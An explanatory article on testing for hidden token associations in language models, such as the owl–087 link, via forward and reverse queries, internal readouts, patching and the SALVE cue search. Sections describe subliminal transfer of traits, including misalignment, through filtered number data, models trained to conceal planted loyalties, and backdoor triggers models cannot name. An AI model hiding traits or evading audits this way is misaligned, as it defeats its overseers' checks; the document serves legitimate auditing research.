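# Output queries and internal tracing as tests for hidden associations in language models

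## What a hidden association is and what would count as finding one

A language model can link two things that have no evident connection in meaning. The standard example is "owl" and the number 087. Zur, Loftus and colleagues found in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that instructing a model to love owls slightly raised the probability of 087. When they then told the model to love 087 and asked for its favourite animal, "owl" moved into the five most likely answers.

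A link of this sort is a hidden association. The concept under test ("owl") is the cue, and the apparently unrelated output (087) is the linked token. Researchers can look for the link by asking the model questions and scoring its answers, or by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The two approaches sometimes give conflicting results, in good part because "link" can refer to at least four different facts about a model.

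### How a model scores a token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or strings of digits from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 the string 087 is a single token, while Qwen3 splits it into three digits. The text passes through a stack of layers (32 in the smaller of the two Llama models that matter most here, 80 in the larger). After each layer, the model has a vector (a list of numbers) called a hidden state for each token position.

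To score candidates for the next token, the model takes the hidden state *h* at the last position after the last layer and compares it with each token's output vector *w*. Training fixes the output vectors, and they stay the same for every prompt. The dot product of the two, plus in some models a constant *b* for that token, is the token's logit *z*, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

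$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The vocabulary has four tokens, each an action in a customer-support system, and each vector has two entries. With the hidden state (1.0, 0.5), the token "lookup_order", whose output vector is (2.0, 1.0), gets a logit of 2.5. The token "escalate_case", with output vector (1.0, 0.5) and a constant of 0.1, gets 1.35. The other two get 1.0 and −1.0. Softmax turns the four logits into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

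Every token shares the denominator, so a token's probability depends on all the logits. If the hidden state doubles to (2.0, 1.0), the logits of "lookup_order" and "escalate_case" both rise, because their output vectors point in exactly the same direction. The logit of "escalate_case" rises from 1.35 to 2.6, but its probability falls from 0.202 to about 0.08 because the logit of "lookup_order" rises much more.

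One more term: fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Interest in pairs like owl and 087 grew out of an experiment on training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had this "teacher" write sequences of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only the completions that matched a strict number format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal substantially more often than the original model did, and more often than a comparison student trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction. They call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from training data that never mentions it. They found the same effect with other animals, trees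 and misaligned behaviour, even after removing numbers with bad associations such as 666. Neither manual inspection nor language-model classifiers reliably found the trait in the data. The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, so whatever the numbers carry seems to be specific to the model that wrote them. For example, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher shifted a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student.

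Zur and colleagues proposed that pairs such as owl and 087 do the carrying. Their token entanglement hypothesis has three steps:

1. The instruction to love owls raises the teacher's probability for "owl" in whatever it writes next, lists of numbers included.
2. Raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of its entangled tokens, such as 087, so these turn up more often in the training data.
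3. The student learns to give 087 a higher probability, and this raises its probability for "owl".

The teacher's probabilities for any one token shift only slightly, but the hypothesis is that the student can learn this shift from roughly 30,000 samples.

Zur and colleagues use the softmax bottleneck, an idea that goes back to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), to explain why raising one token would raise another. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but a hidden state has only a few thousand dimensions, which leaves room for only a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions. Some of the tokens' output vectors therefore have to overlap. If the vectors of "owl" and 087 overlap, pushing the hidden state along the owl vector also raises the logit of 087, by the size of the push times the dot product of the two vectors. "Lookup_order" and "escalate_case" are the extreme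 case, where no hidden state can raise one logit without raising the other.

This is a reasonable mechanism, but the bottleneck alone guarantees only that there is overlap somewhere in the vocabulary and doesn't determine where. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) found that the tokens most closely aligned with "owl" were other spellings of owl and relatives such as "eagle", which is roughly what one would expect without any theory of entanglement. The constraint is also fairly loose. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough for a model to give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary. Overlap also raises a logit, whereas the hypothesis is about probabilities. For a small push, a token's probability rises only if its logit gains more than the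 probability-weighted average gain over the vocabulary, and "escalate_case" fails that condition despite perfect alignment.

The hypothesis therefore needs separate evidence, and some exists. In the number data from the original experiment, for most animals, the entangled numbers appeared more often in that animal's dataset than in the others. However, when Zur and colleagues stopped a teacher from sampling tokens below 5% probability, the success rate of owl transfer in GPT-4.1 nano fell only from 60% to about 28%. They conclude that low-probability tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

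### Four meanings of "link"

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, separates four claims that the word "entanglement" tends to run together, and measures each of them in Llama 3.1 with 18 animals:

- The outputs vary together. A forward query sets the cue in the prompt and scores the number; a reverse query sets the number and scores the animal. Numbers that score high in one direction also tend to score high in the other.
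- The output vectors align. The fixed vectors for "owl" and 087 point in similar directions, which researchers measure by the cosine of the angle between them.
- The answer can be read from a hidden state. With 087 in the prompt, some readout (a method that recovers information from a hidden state without changing it) finds "owl" there before the model has finished computing.
- The hidden state controls the answer. If a researcher copies that state from the 087 run, the donor, into a run with a different number, the recipient, the recipient's animal answer follows 087. This copying is called patching.

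It's tempting to treat the list as a ladder on which each rung comes free with the one before. None of them does.

Two outputs can vary together even when their output vectors are perpendicular. Suppose "owl" has the output vector (1, 0) and 087 has (0, 1). If an instruction to love owls moves the final hidden state from (0, 0) to (2, 2), both logits rise by 2. The link comes entirely from the layers that compute the hidden state. Something similar may happen as models grow. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, Velmurugan found no clear change in how much the outputs vary together, but output-vector similarity became a worse predictor of the animal scores.

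Two tokens can have aligned output vectors even when a hidden state has no component along either one. Suppose the output vector for "owl" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for 087 is (0.8, 0.6, 0), so their cosine is 0.8. A hidden state of (0, 0, 3) gives both tokens a logit of zero. The alignment is a fixed property of the model, but whether a hidden state has a component along these vectors depends on the prompt, the layer and the position. In Velmurugan's measurements, a readout at the number's position recovered very little about the upcoming animal answer, and a readout at the position just before the answer recovered more.

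The difference between information that can be read from a model and information that controls its output is easiest to see in a toy task. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe, a small predictor fitted to the models' hidden states, could estimate how many brackets were open at each point. On the harder versions of the task, its estimates correlated at 0.67 with the true number. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy at all, so they could close brackets without those directions. When the researchers instead blocked each closing bracket's access to the opening bracket it had to match, accuracy on long-distance pairs fell by 97 percentage points.

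These models are tiny, but the problem apparently occurs in larger ones too. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects truthfulness in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and broke it down into component features. Removing features that ranked high for the probe, but not for the model's own True/False answer, flipped 6% of answers. Removing features that ranked high for both flipped 13 to 27%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So the probe-only features had some effect, but a high weight in the probe was a poor guide to what the model used.

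*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in vision models that count objects. Patching some middle-layer states changed the predicted count, although trained probes recovered little about the count from those states. Failing to decode information from a state is therefore weak evidence that the state has no influence.

"False positive" and "false negative" therefore need a separate definition for each claim. Every claim concerns the pair, so a test has to find a pair-specific association, which is what remains of a score after removing the general effects of the cue and of the token. In the table, "base rate" means the probability of a token under a neutral prompt.

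| Claim about owl and 087 | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Their outputs vary together | The scores look high for general reasons: 087 has a high base rate, or any animal instruction lifts it | The association exists, but the test misses it, for instance by scoring only the first digit where a model splits 087 into three |
| Their output vectors align | The cosine is high, but 087 aligns just as well with every other animal | The test compares the wrong vectors, such as "owl" when the overlap involves "Owls" |
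| "Owl" can be read from a hidden state | The readout supplies the answer: a trained probe learned the pairing from its own training examples | The information sits at another layer or position, or in a form that the readout cannot decode |
| The hidden state controls the answer | The copied state merely disrupts the computation, and a state from any other number would have the same effect | The state does matter, but the test patches the wrong layer or position, or a second route restores the original answer |

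A measurement can support the claim in one row but not the claim in another. A researcher who finds that owl and 087 vary together, and reports that they share a direction among the output vectors, may have measured everything correctly but made the wrong claim.

### Who needs the answer

Alignment auditors look for hidden or unintended behaviours in AI systems, which the systems may not disclose. To study this under controlled conditions, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours (a secret geopolitical loyalty, for example), and trained them not to admit to it. An association between a harmless-looking output and a concealed loyalty could give an auditor a clue when direct questions fail. But an auditor who can only query the model can establish only that outputs vary together. The other three claims require access to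 the model's weights or hidden states.

People who filter training data need to know what to remove. Madl removed single-token brand names from the training signal, so the student never trained on them directly, but its average probability for the forbidden name still rose to 0.40. Tokens with neighbouring output vectors transmitted the preference, and the effect almost disappeared when Madl removed the overlap between their vectors and the name's. Those neighbours are often related in meaning, unlike owl and 087, so this doesn't confirm the explanation for the numbers. But it shows that a filter that looks only for the name can pass data that still transmits the preference. A false negative leaves the carrier in the data, and a false positive discards good examples.

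Using a hidden association to explain trait transfer requires the most evidence. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a single steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. They also cite Schrodi and colleagues' finding that transfer persists when the training data contains no entangled tokens. If that's right, the link between owl and 087 could be real in the finished model but unnecessary for the student's new preference. Velmurugan's experiments keep the model's weights fixed, so even the patching results cannot show what happens during training.

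## Measuring an association by asking in both directions

A researcher can test whether owl and 087 vary together by running a forward and a reverse query, without examining the model's internals. Velmurugan describes the procedure in enough detail to repeat it, and credits the two-way design to *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (2025), Zur and colleagues' workshop follow-up to their first post.

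### The procedure

1. Write two system messages (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that differ only in what the model is supposed to love. Velmurugan's animal message begins "You love [animal]", adds that the model thinks about the animal all the time, and ends by telling it to let this love show in its answers. The number message does the same for a number. After either one come the question "What is your favorite animal?" and the opening words of a reply, "My favorite animal is the", which the model has to continue.
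2. Record the base rates. Run the question and the opening words with neither instruction, and save the probability of every animal and every number as the next token.
3. Run the forward query: put an animal in the system message and save the probability of each number.
4. Run the reverse query: put a number in the system message and save the probability of each animal.
5. For each animal, correlate the forward scores with the reverse scores over all the numbers.

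The forward query measures the probability of 087 after "My favorite animal is the", even though no sensible reply continues that way. If loving owls makes 087 more likely wherever it makes "owl" more likely, the increase should appear here, however small the probability.

In symbols, the score of a token *t* after a prompt *x* is the logarithm of its probability, and the association for an animal *a* is a correlation over the numbers *n*:

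$$s(t \mid x) = \log\left(p(t \mid x) + 10^{-12}\right), \qquad r_a = \mathrm{corr}_n\{\,s(n \mid a),\; s(a \mid n)\,\}$$

The tiny constant only keeps the logarithm finite when a probability rounds to zero. If the numbers that score high under "You love owls" are also the ones that make "owl" more likely when the model is told to love those numbers, *r* is positive for owls.

Velmurugan used 18 animals, including owl, eagle, wolf, octopus and sea turtle, and dropped none after seeing the results. The numbers are the 1,110 tokens in Llama's vocabulary made up of one to three digits. One run of the model gives a probability for every token, so the experiment needs only 18 forward prompts, 1,110 reverse prompts and one neutral prompt.

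Researchers also have to choose which token represents the animal. Velmurugan follows the original protocol and scores the first token of the animal's name. If a model splits "sea turtle" after the first word, the scored token is "sea", which could also begin "sea lion". *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) scores plurals such as "owls" and "eagles" instead. The singular and plural are different tokens, so two studies of the same animal may measure slightly different things.

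The mean correlation over the 18 animals was 0.109 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.085 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The interval for the difference, −0.056 to +0.009, includes zero, so it is unclear whether the association weakens with model size.

These correlations are small. At 0.109, the forward scores account for about 1% of the variation in the reverse scores. But the correlations are probably not just noise. If the 1,110 numbers were independent, chance would typically give a single animal a correlation about 0.03 above or below zero, and the average over 18 animals should be closer to zero than that. The numbers aren't really independent, so this is only a rough guide. Testing whether the correlation is specific to each pair requires the corrections in the next section.

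The association did not appear in two small Qwen3 models. These models split a number into its digits, so a number's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its digits, each conditional on the digits before it. For the 1,000 three-digit strings, the mean correlation was −0.050 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with an interval that includes zero, and −0.048 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, with an interval just below zero. Scoring only the first digit gave correlations of +0.024 and +0.021. The different result could be an effect of how Qwen splits numbers, but the Qwen models also differ from the Llama models in size, architecture and training data, and Velmurugan doesn't claim to separate these factors.

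### What the reverse query can do to a model

Some pairs are very strongly linked, but a correlation over 1,110 numbers reveals little about them. When Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. They use the term subliminal prompting for shifting a model's stated preference by putting a linked token in the prompt, without any training.

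To find the numbers, they instructed the model to love an animal and took the numeric tokens with the highest probability. Chauhan and Shah, and the re-analysis *Was it owl a dream*, later described this step instead as picking the numbers whose probability rises most over a neutral prompt. The two rules can pick different numbers. If one number has probability 0.001 with or without the owl instruction, and the instruction raises another from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the first rule ranks the unchanged number higher, while the second ranks it lower. Only the second rule measures the instruction's effect, because it accounts for each number's base rate.

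In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Chauhan and Shah compare each animal's probability when the system message includes "you love *n*" with its base rate, measured using the same question and an empty system message. They report the largest value over the numbers tested, which is a sensible way to find a strong pair but a poor estimate of a typical value.

Zur and colleagues report that subliminal prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals and subliminal learning for 7 of the same 18. Both worked for bear, cat and penguin, and both failed for bull, dog and lion. The researchers take the overlap to mean that token entanglement drives both effects.

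This comparison calls for caution for three reasons. First, the 7 depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) obtained strong transfer for eagles with a training setting not used in the original experiment, whose own setting gave only a weak effect. An animal can therefore count as a failure in one setup and a success in another. Second, some animals may be easier to shift by any means, which would produce an overlap without a shared mechanism. Third, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) trace subliminal learning to a small set of "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different biases would predict different tokens, rather than to global token entanglement.

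Two readers of the forum version of Zur and colleagues' post raised further problems. One cited a result from the original subliminal learning experiment, where rearranging the same numbers across the responses drastically reduced transmission. If individual numbers like 087 carried the whole effect, their order should hardly matter. The other reader pointed out that the reverse query measures the probability of "owl" at a later position than the one where 087 appears. The entanglement hypothesis is about two outputs at the same position, but in the reverse query 087 is an input, separated from the answer by many layers of computation. As a more direct test, this reader suggested asking the model to repeat the word "owl" and checking whether 087 gets a higher probability than other numbers at the position where "owl" should come.

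*Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, a student poster by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues, suggests that these layers do matter. Telling a model to love a number linked to an animal raised the probability that it would name that animal as its favourite from 1% to 93% when the number was in ordinary decimal digits. The probability was still 75% with Roman numerals, 71% in Chinese and 34% in Thai. A Roman numeral doesn't contain the decimal token, so the effect can't depend entirely on that token's own vectors. It seems to depend partly on the number's value. This work is preliminary, and a comparison with unrelated numbers in Roman numerals is needed to show how much of the 75% is due to this particular number.

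A successful query also doesn't show where a link came from. In Zur and colleagues' work, the number 747 is linked to "eagle", which one forum reader thought a human might find obvious because of the aeroplane. The same reader noticed that several chatbots connect 121 with owls, and suggested that the link came from an 1827 book of American birds in which the snowy owl is on plate 121. If so, the chatbots learned the link from text in the ordinary way, and it seems hidden only to people who haven't seen the book.

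### Why the two directions can disagree

It would be natural to expect the forward and reverse queries to agree, because for ordinary probabilities they must. Suppose *a* and *n* are two events with a single joint distribution, for instance that a randomly chosen page mentions an owl and that it mentions 087. Then:

$$\log p(a \mid n) - \log p(a) = \log \frac{p(a, n)}{p(a)\,p(n)} = \log p(n \mid a) - \log p(n)$$

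The left side is how much *n* raises the probability of *a* over its base rate, and the right side is how much *a* raises the probability of *n*. The middle expression, which statisticians call the pointwise mutual information, is symmetric in *a* and *n*, so the two sides are equal for any data. For example, if 1% of pages mention an owl, 0.01% mention 087, and 0.0002% mention both, then 2% of the pages with 087 mention an owl, and 0.02% of the pages with an owl mention 087. Each is double its base rate.

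The two queries don't meet the requirements for this because they involve four events rather than two. In the forward query, the condition is that the system message contains "You love owls", and the outcome is that the next token is 087. In the reverse query, the condition is that the system message contains "You love 087", and the outcome is that the next token is "owl". The true inverse of the forward query would measure the probability that the system message said "You love owls", given that the reply continues with 087. Nobody runs that query, and chat models normally receive their system messages rather than write them.

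Loving 23 multiplied the probability of "cat" by 90. If the identity held, loving cats would also multiply the probability of 23 by 90, which is impossible if 23 has a base rate above about 1.1% at that point. If the base rate is lower, a 90-fold increase is possible, but nothing in the model guarantees it.

Arithmetic doesn't force the two queries to agree, so agreement is a finding about the model. A mismatch means that the computation from "You love owls" to a number differs from the computation from "You love 087" to an animal. It isn't a contradiction in the model, and it doesn't prove that there's no link. If the forward query shows a rise and the reverse query doesn't, the layers that process 087 in a system message may treat it as a quantity and never bring in anything about owls. In the opposite case, the animal instruction may push so much probability onto animal names that the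 probability of any number at that position falls, even if its logit has risen.

Velmurugan's correlation of 0.109 doesn't measure how far the model is from obeying the identity. Under the identity, base-rate-corrected scores would correlate perfectly, but the formula uses uncorrected scores. The forward score therefore still includes the number's base rate, which varies from number to number and can change the correlation. The animal's base rate is the same for every number, so not correcting for it has no effect.

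How much this matters is easy to work out. Assume that the identity holds exactly, and that the numbers' base rates are unrelated to the strength of their links with owls. If the logarithms of the base rates vary *k* times as much as the links do (measured by standard deviation), the correlation between the uncorrected scores is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2}}$$

With *k* = 9, *r* is about 0.11. A model in which the two directions agreed perfectly could therefore produce Velmurugan's figure if some numbers were much more common than others. So the base rate in step 2 is necessary even for someone who worries only about missing a link.

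### Reading probabilities or counting answers

Everything so far assumes that the researcher can see the model's probabilities. A researcher who sees only the written answers has to estimate those probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, which soon becomes impractical for rare tokens.

Suppose an owl instruction doubles the probability of 087, from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of samples needed for each prompt:

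$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it's real. The researcher would need about 235,000 samples with the owl instruction and another 235,000 without it. Even then, 087 would appear only about 47 times with the instruction and 24 times without it. Reading the logits takes one run per prompt and gives both probabilities exactly.

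Detecting a doubling of a small probability takes about 23.5/p samples per prompt, where p is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, which is typical of an animal in the reverse query, about 2,300 samples are enough. Nief and colleagues sample 5,000 answers per model (100 for each of 50 questions), which is plenty for effects of tens of percentage points but far too few for a token with a probability of 0.0001.

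The same calculation bears on the token entanglement hypothesis, which relies on a student learning from small shifts in probability across about 30,000 sampled numbers. If the probability of 087 rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, it would appear about six times in 30,000 samples instead of three, a difference that often arises by chance. In a list of three-digit numbers, however, the base rate of 087 might be closer to 1 in 1,000, and detecting a doubling from that rate takes only about 23,500 samples. A student also trains on all the shifted tokens at once, so it can learn from a pattern in which no single number stands out.

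Some commercial interfaces return log probabilities for only the most likely tokens. In a comment on the forum post by Cloud and colleagues, a reader compared the top 20 tokens from an owl-trained GPT-4.1 nano with those from the original model. Twenty tokens are often enough for a reverse query, where the likely answers are animals, but a number with a probability of 0.0001 would rarely make the list in a forward query. The reader also asked for the model's *least* favourite animal, and the owl-trained model again answered "owl" somewhat more often than the base rate. So at least part of the training's effect was to make "owl" a more likely word in answers about animals, whether or not the model "likes" owls.

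Exact probabilities remove the sampling noise, but they apply only to one wording of one prompt. Another wording may give a different answer, and measuring the first wording more precisely will not show whether it does.

### Links that run one way

A more serious problem is that a query can fail to reveal a link that exists. For example, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model trained on "A is B" doesn't automatically learn "B is A". GPT-3 and Llama-1 models fine-tuned on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" could not say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It was right 79% of the time when asked for a celebrity's parent (who is Tom Cruise's mother?), but 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the famous child.

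Berglund and colleagues report that when the fine-tuned models answered wrongly, their logits also showed no trace of the fact, since the correct name was no more likely than a random one. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. In the simplified model it analyses, training on forward statements alone fills in the part of a weight matrix that leads from A to B and leaves the part from B to A at zero. The correct answer to the reverse question then has no higher logit than any wrong one, so a more sensitive measurement of the logits would not detect the association either.

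Models fail on reversed facts because of the order in which the training text presents them, not because they lack understanding. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates these two explanations in controlled experiments and finds that training on both orders brings forward and reverse accuracy almost level. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested what the training must contain. Standard next-token training gave close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts. Training the model to fill in hidden parts of a sentence did much better, up to 100% on the simplest dataset. But when they never hid A, so that the model never had to predict it, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check.

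In models that could answer in both directions, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal state that produces B from A with the state that produces A from B. The two states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not find a consistent change from one to the other that distinguished true reversals from all the comparison facts. The researchers conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries, though a more complicated, nonlinear connection remains possible. If they're right, a pair that passes both queries may still consist of two one-way links.

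Whether the reversal curse applies to owl and 087 depends on where the link comes from. If the link comes from overlap between their output vectors, there is no particular reason to expect a reversal curse, because the dot product of "owl" with 087 is the same as that of 087 with "owl". If the model learned the link from text in which one always comes before the other, a one-way result is expected. This matters especially for planted associations, because researchers often train them in one direction only. When a reverse query finds nothing in such a model, the reason may lie more in the training data than in the test.

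*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B doesn't always give a valid reverse question. "Tom Cruise's mother" has a proper inverse, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son". But if a model told to love owls is more likely to write 087, it doesn't follow that a model told to love 087 should favour owls, so the reverse query tests a second claim that may be false even when the first is true.

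### Asking a model for its own trigger

The reversal curse matters when an auditor wants to know what triggers a bad behaviour. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger is present, such as a particular word or date. Whoever plants one trains the model to produce the behaviour in response to the trigger. The auditor sees or suspects the behaviour and has to work back to the trigger.

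In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to have backdoors and then questioned them. In multiple-choice tests, the models had some ability to report whether they had a backdoor, and they could recognise the trigger when it was among the options. They could not produce the trigger when asked openly for a prompt that would make them misbehave. This failure isn't concealment, because the models hadn't been trained to keep a secret (a later section covers models that have).

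*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) found that an obvious remedy, adding reversed examples to the training, did not reliably teach models to name their triggers when tested under a wider range of conditions. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, helped substantially across five types of backdoor. But this extra stage changes the model, so the auditor is no longer testing quite the same model they started with.

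The contrast between recognising and naming a trigger is a good reason to score candidates instead of asking open questions. A multiple-choice question puts the trigger in the prompt, so the model can use the association in the direction it learned. This only works if someone has already thought of the trigger.

### The wrong context

A query can also miss a link because the rest of the prompt is wrong. Nief and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured particular animals. They varied the system message both during training and when asking the students for their favourite animal. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use.

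With the wolf as the teacher's favourite and a correction of rank 32, they found the following percentages of answers that mentioned a wolf:

| System message in training | Asked with Qwen's default message | Asked with an empty message | Asked with a ChatGPT message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default message | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT message | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty message | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

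The default message identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, and the ChatGPT message replaces these names with ChatGPT and OpenAI. In the first row, the wolf appears in half of the answers with the training message but in 12.9% with an empty system message. The second figure is not far above the overall baseline of 8.9% that Nief and colleagues give, so a researcher who used only the empty message might well conclude that nothing had transferred.

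Each column compares students under the same system message. With an empty message, the students trained on either of the other messages name the wolf about 13% of the time. The two mismatched students name it 19.9% and 18.8% of the time with the ChatGPT message, and 0.7% and 2.3% of the time with Qwen's own message. Each system message seems to have its own base rate for "wolf", largely regardless of training. If so, the 19.9% in the first row is roughly what the ChatGPT message produces by itself, rather than weak transfer to a new context, as a comparison with 8.9% would suggest. The 50.4% should then be compared with a base rate of perhaps 1 or 2%, which makes the effect much larger than it first appears. So the neutral prompt in step 2 should keep the same system message, apart from the instruction under test.

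This sensitivity seems to come partly from the name. When Nief and colleagues switched on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system message, most of the effect for cats and eagles came back, but the effect was largely gone when they switched the correction on everywhere else. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and questioning raised the rate for the wolf to 74.4% at rank 32, while a system message of nonsense sentences gave 10.8%.

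The effect also depended on the LoRA rank. With Qwen's default message, the wolf appeared in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, and 22.0% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. These results are why they call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. A negative result therefore applies only to the training setup and context tested.

They also mention a more mundane source of false negatives. They counted answers that contain the animal's name, but models trained towards wolves often said "wolverine", and models trained towards dragonflies often named bees. Matching on "wolf" misses "wolverine", and it isn't clear how to count it.

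### Searching for the cue

All these queries require someone to guess beforehand what the association involves, such as owls, and an open question to the model may fail for the reasons above. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) replaces the guess with a search for the system message that best explains the suspicious training data.

Let *x* be a request to continue a list of numbers, *y* the teacher's reply, and *s* a candidate system message. They look for the *s* that gives the lowest average loss over the dataset *D*, with the original model's weights held fixed:

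$$\min_s \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right]$$

The search runs a forward query many times, trying different cues and keeping those that make the observed numbers most probable. It can find which cues fit the numbers without asking the model to name a cue from them, so it works even if the association runs only from cue to number.

In theory, the teacher's real instruction should give the lowest loss. With unlimited, unfiltered data, the loss would equal a constant set by the randomness of the teacher's replies, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution and the model's distribution under *s*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The real instruction makes them the same, and under mild conditions no other message does as well. Real datasets are finite and filtered, so this argument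 motivates the method but doesn't guarantee this result.

There are far too many possible messages to try them all, so the method, called SALVE, works in two stages. It first uses gradient descent to find 128 vectors, which don't have to correspond to words, that work well in place of the system message. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, which makes the model put those vectors into words. The model often replies with something generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 16 continuations of each of the four best drafts, tries every candidate as the system message, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. The first stage requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only send questions can't use this test.

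Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5 teachers instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they used its messages as instructions, the model named that animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% with the teacher's real instruction and 4% with an empty message. An earlier method that also puts optimised vectors into words identified the animal in 7 runs, and seven methods that search over text in other ways never did. Several of those seven lowered the loss with gibberish, so a good fit to the data doesn't by itself give a readable cue. Generating many complete descriptions and keeping the best also succeeded in 18 runs, so SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search wasn't decisive here.

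Llama students trained on such lists in the usual way barely changed their favourite animal, yet SALVE recovered the teacher's animal from the same data. The same datasets did shift the Llama students' preference when Hu and colleagues changed the training, either by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system message or by training only the vectors that represent input tokens. A student can therefore pass the favourite-animal question even when its training data carries the association.

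SALVE finds a cue for a whole dataset. It can show that the numbers fit a love of owls, but not that 087 is the number responsible. It also works best when the cue was a written instruction. When Hu and colleagues biased the teacher with a steering vector instead, SALVE identified the animal much less reliably, and its descriptions were less fluent. In roughly a third of those runs, the search produced a description that named the animal but rejected it, apparently because a more generic one fitted the numbers better. An auditor should therefore read the rejected descriptions as well as the selected one.

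## How the output distribution can imitate an association

A forward query can give 087 a high score even if the model has no particular link between owls and 087. The score also depends on how the instruction affects numbers in general, how many numbers the researcher searched, the scoring formula, and how many tokens each number has. Reading exact probabilities doesn't remove any of these effects.

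### Shifts that move every number

For ten animals, Zur and colleagues published how much each number's logit changes when they tell the model to love the animal. The re-analysis *Was it owl a dream* found that these changes differed greatly between animals. Every number's logit rose by about 9 with the peacock, while with the octopus they all fell, including that of the "most entangled" number, which fell by 0.06. Each animal's changes formed their own hump in the histogram, and its entangled numbers were just the right-hand tail of that hump.

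A number's gain therefore depends mostly on the animal and very little on the number. A gain of 9 multiplies the exponential of the logit by about 8,100, but if every token in the vocabulary gained 9, no probability would change. The published changes cover only numbers, so they don't show how much the logits of other tokens changed. If one number gains 9.1 and another gains 9.0, the odds between them change by a factor of only 1.1.

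Numbers have general effects too. Some are common in any context, and some may rise after an instruction to love anything at all. Double centring removes both kinds of effect. The researcher puts the scores in a table with a row for each animal and a column for each number, then subtracts the row mean and the column mean from every entry. This subtracts the overall mean twice, so the researcher adds it back once:

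$$r_{an} = x_{an} - \bar{x}_{a\cdot} - \bar{x}_{\cdot n} + \bar{x}$$

Here is an example with invented logit changes for three numbers:

| | Number A | Number B | Number C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Octopus | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.15 | 4.25 |

For the peacock and number A, the residual is 9.1 − 9.0 − 4.5 + 4.25 = −0.15. The peacock's three residuals are −0.15, 0.15 and 0, and the octopus's are 0.15, −0.15 and 0. Ranking by raw gain would pair the peacock with A, but after centring, A is the peacock's worst number and B is its best, because A also does well with the octopus.

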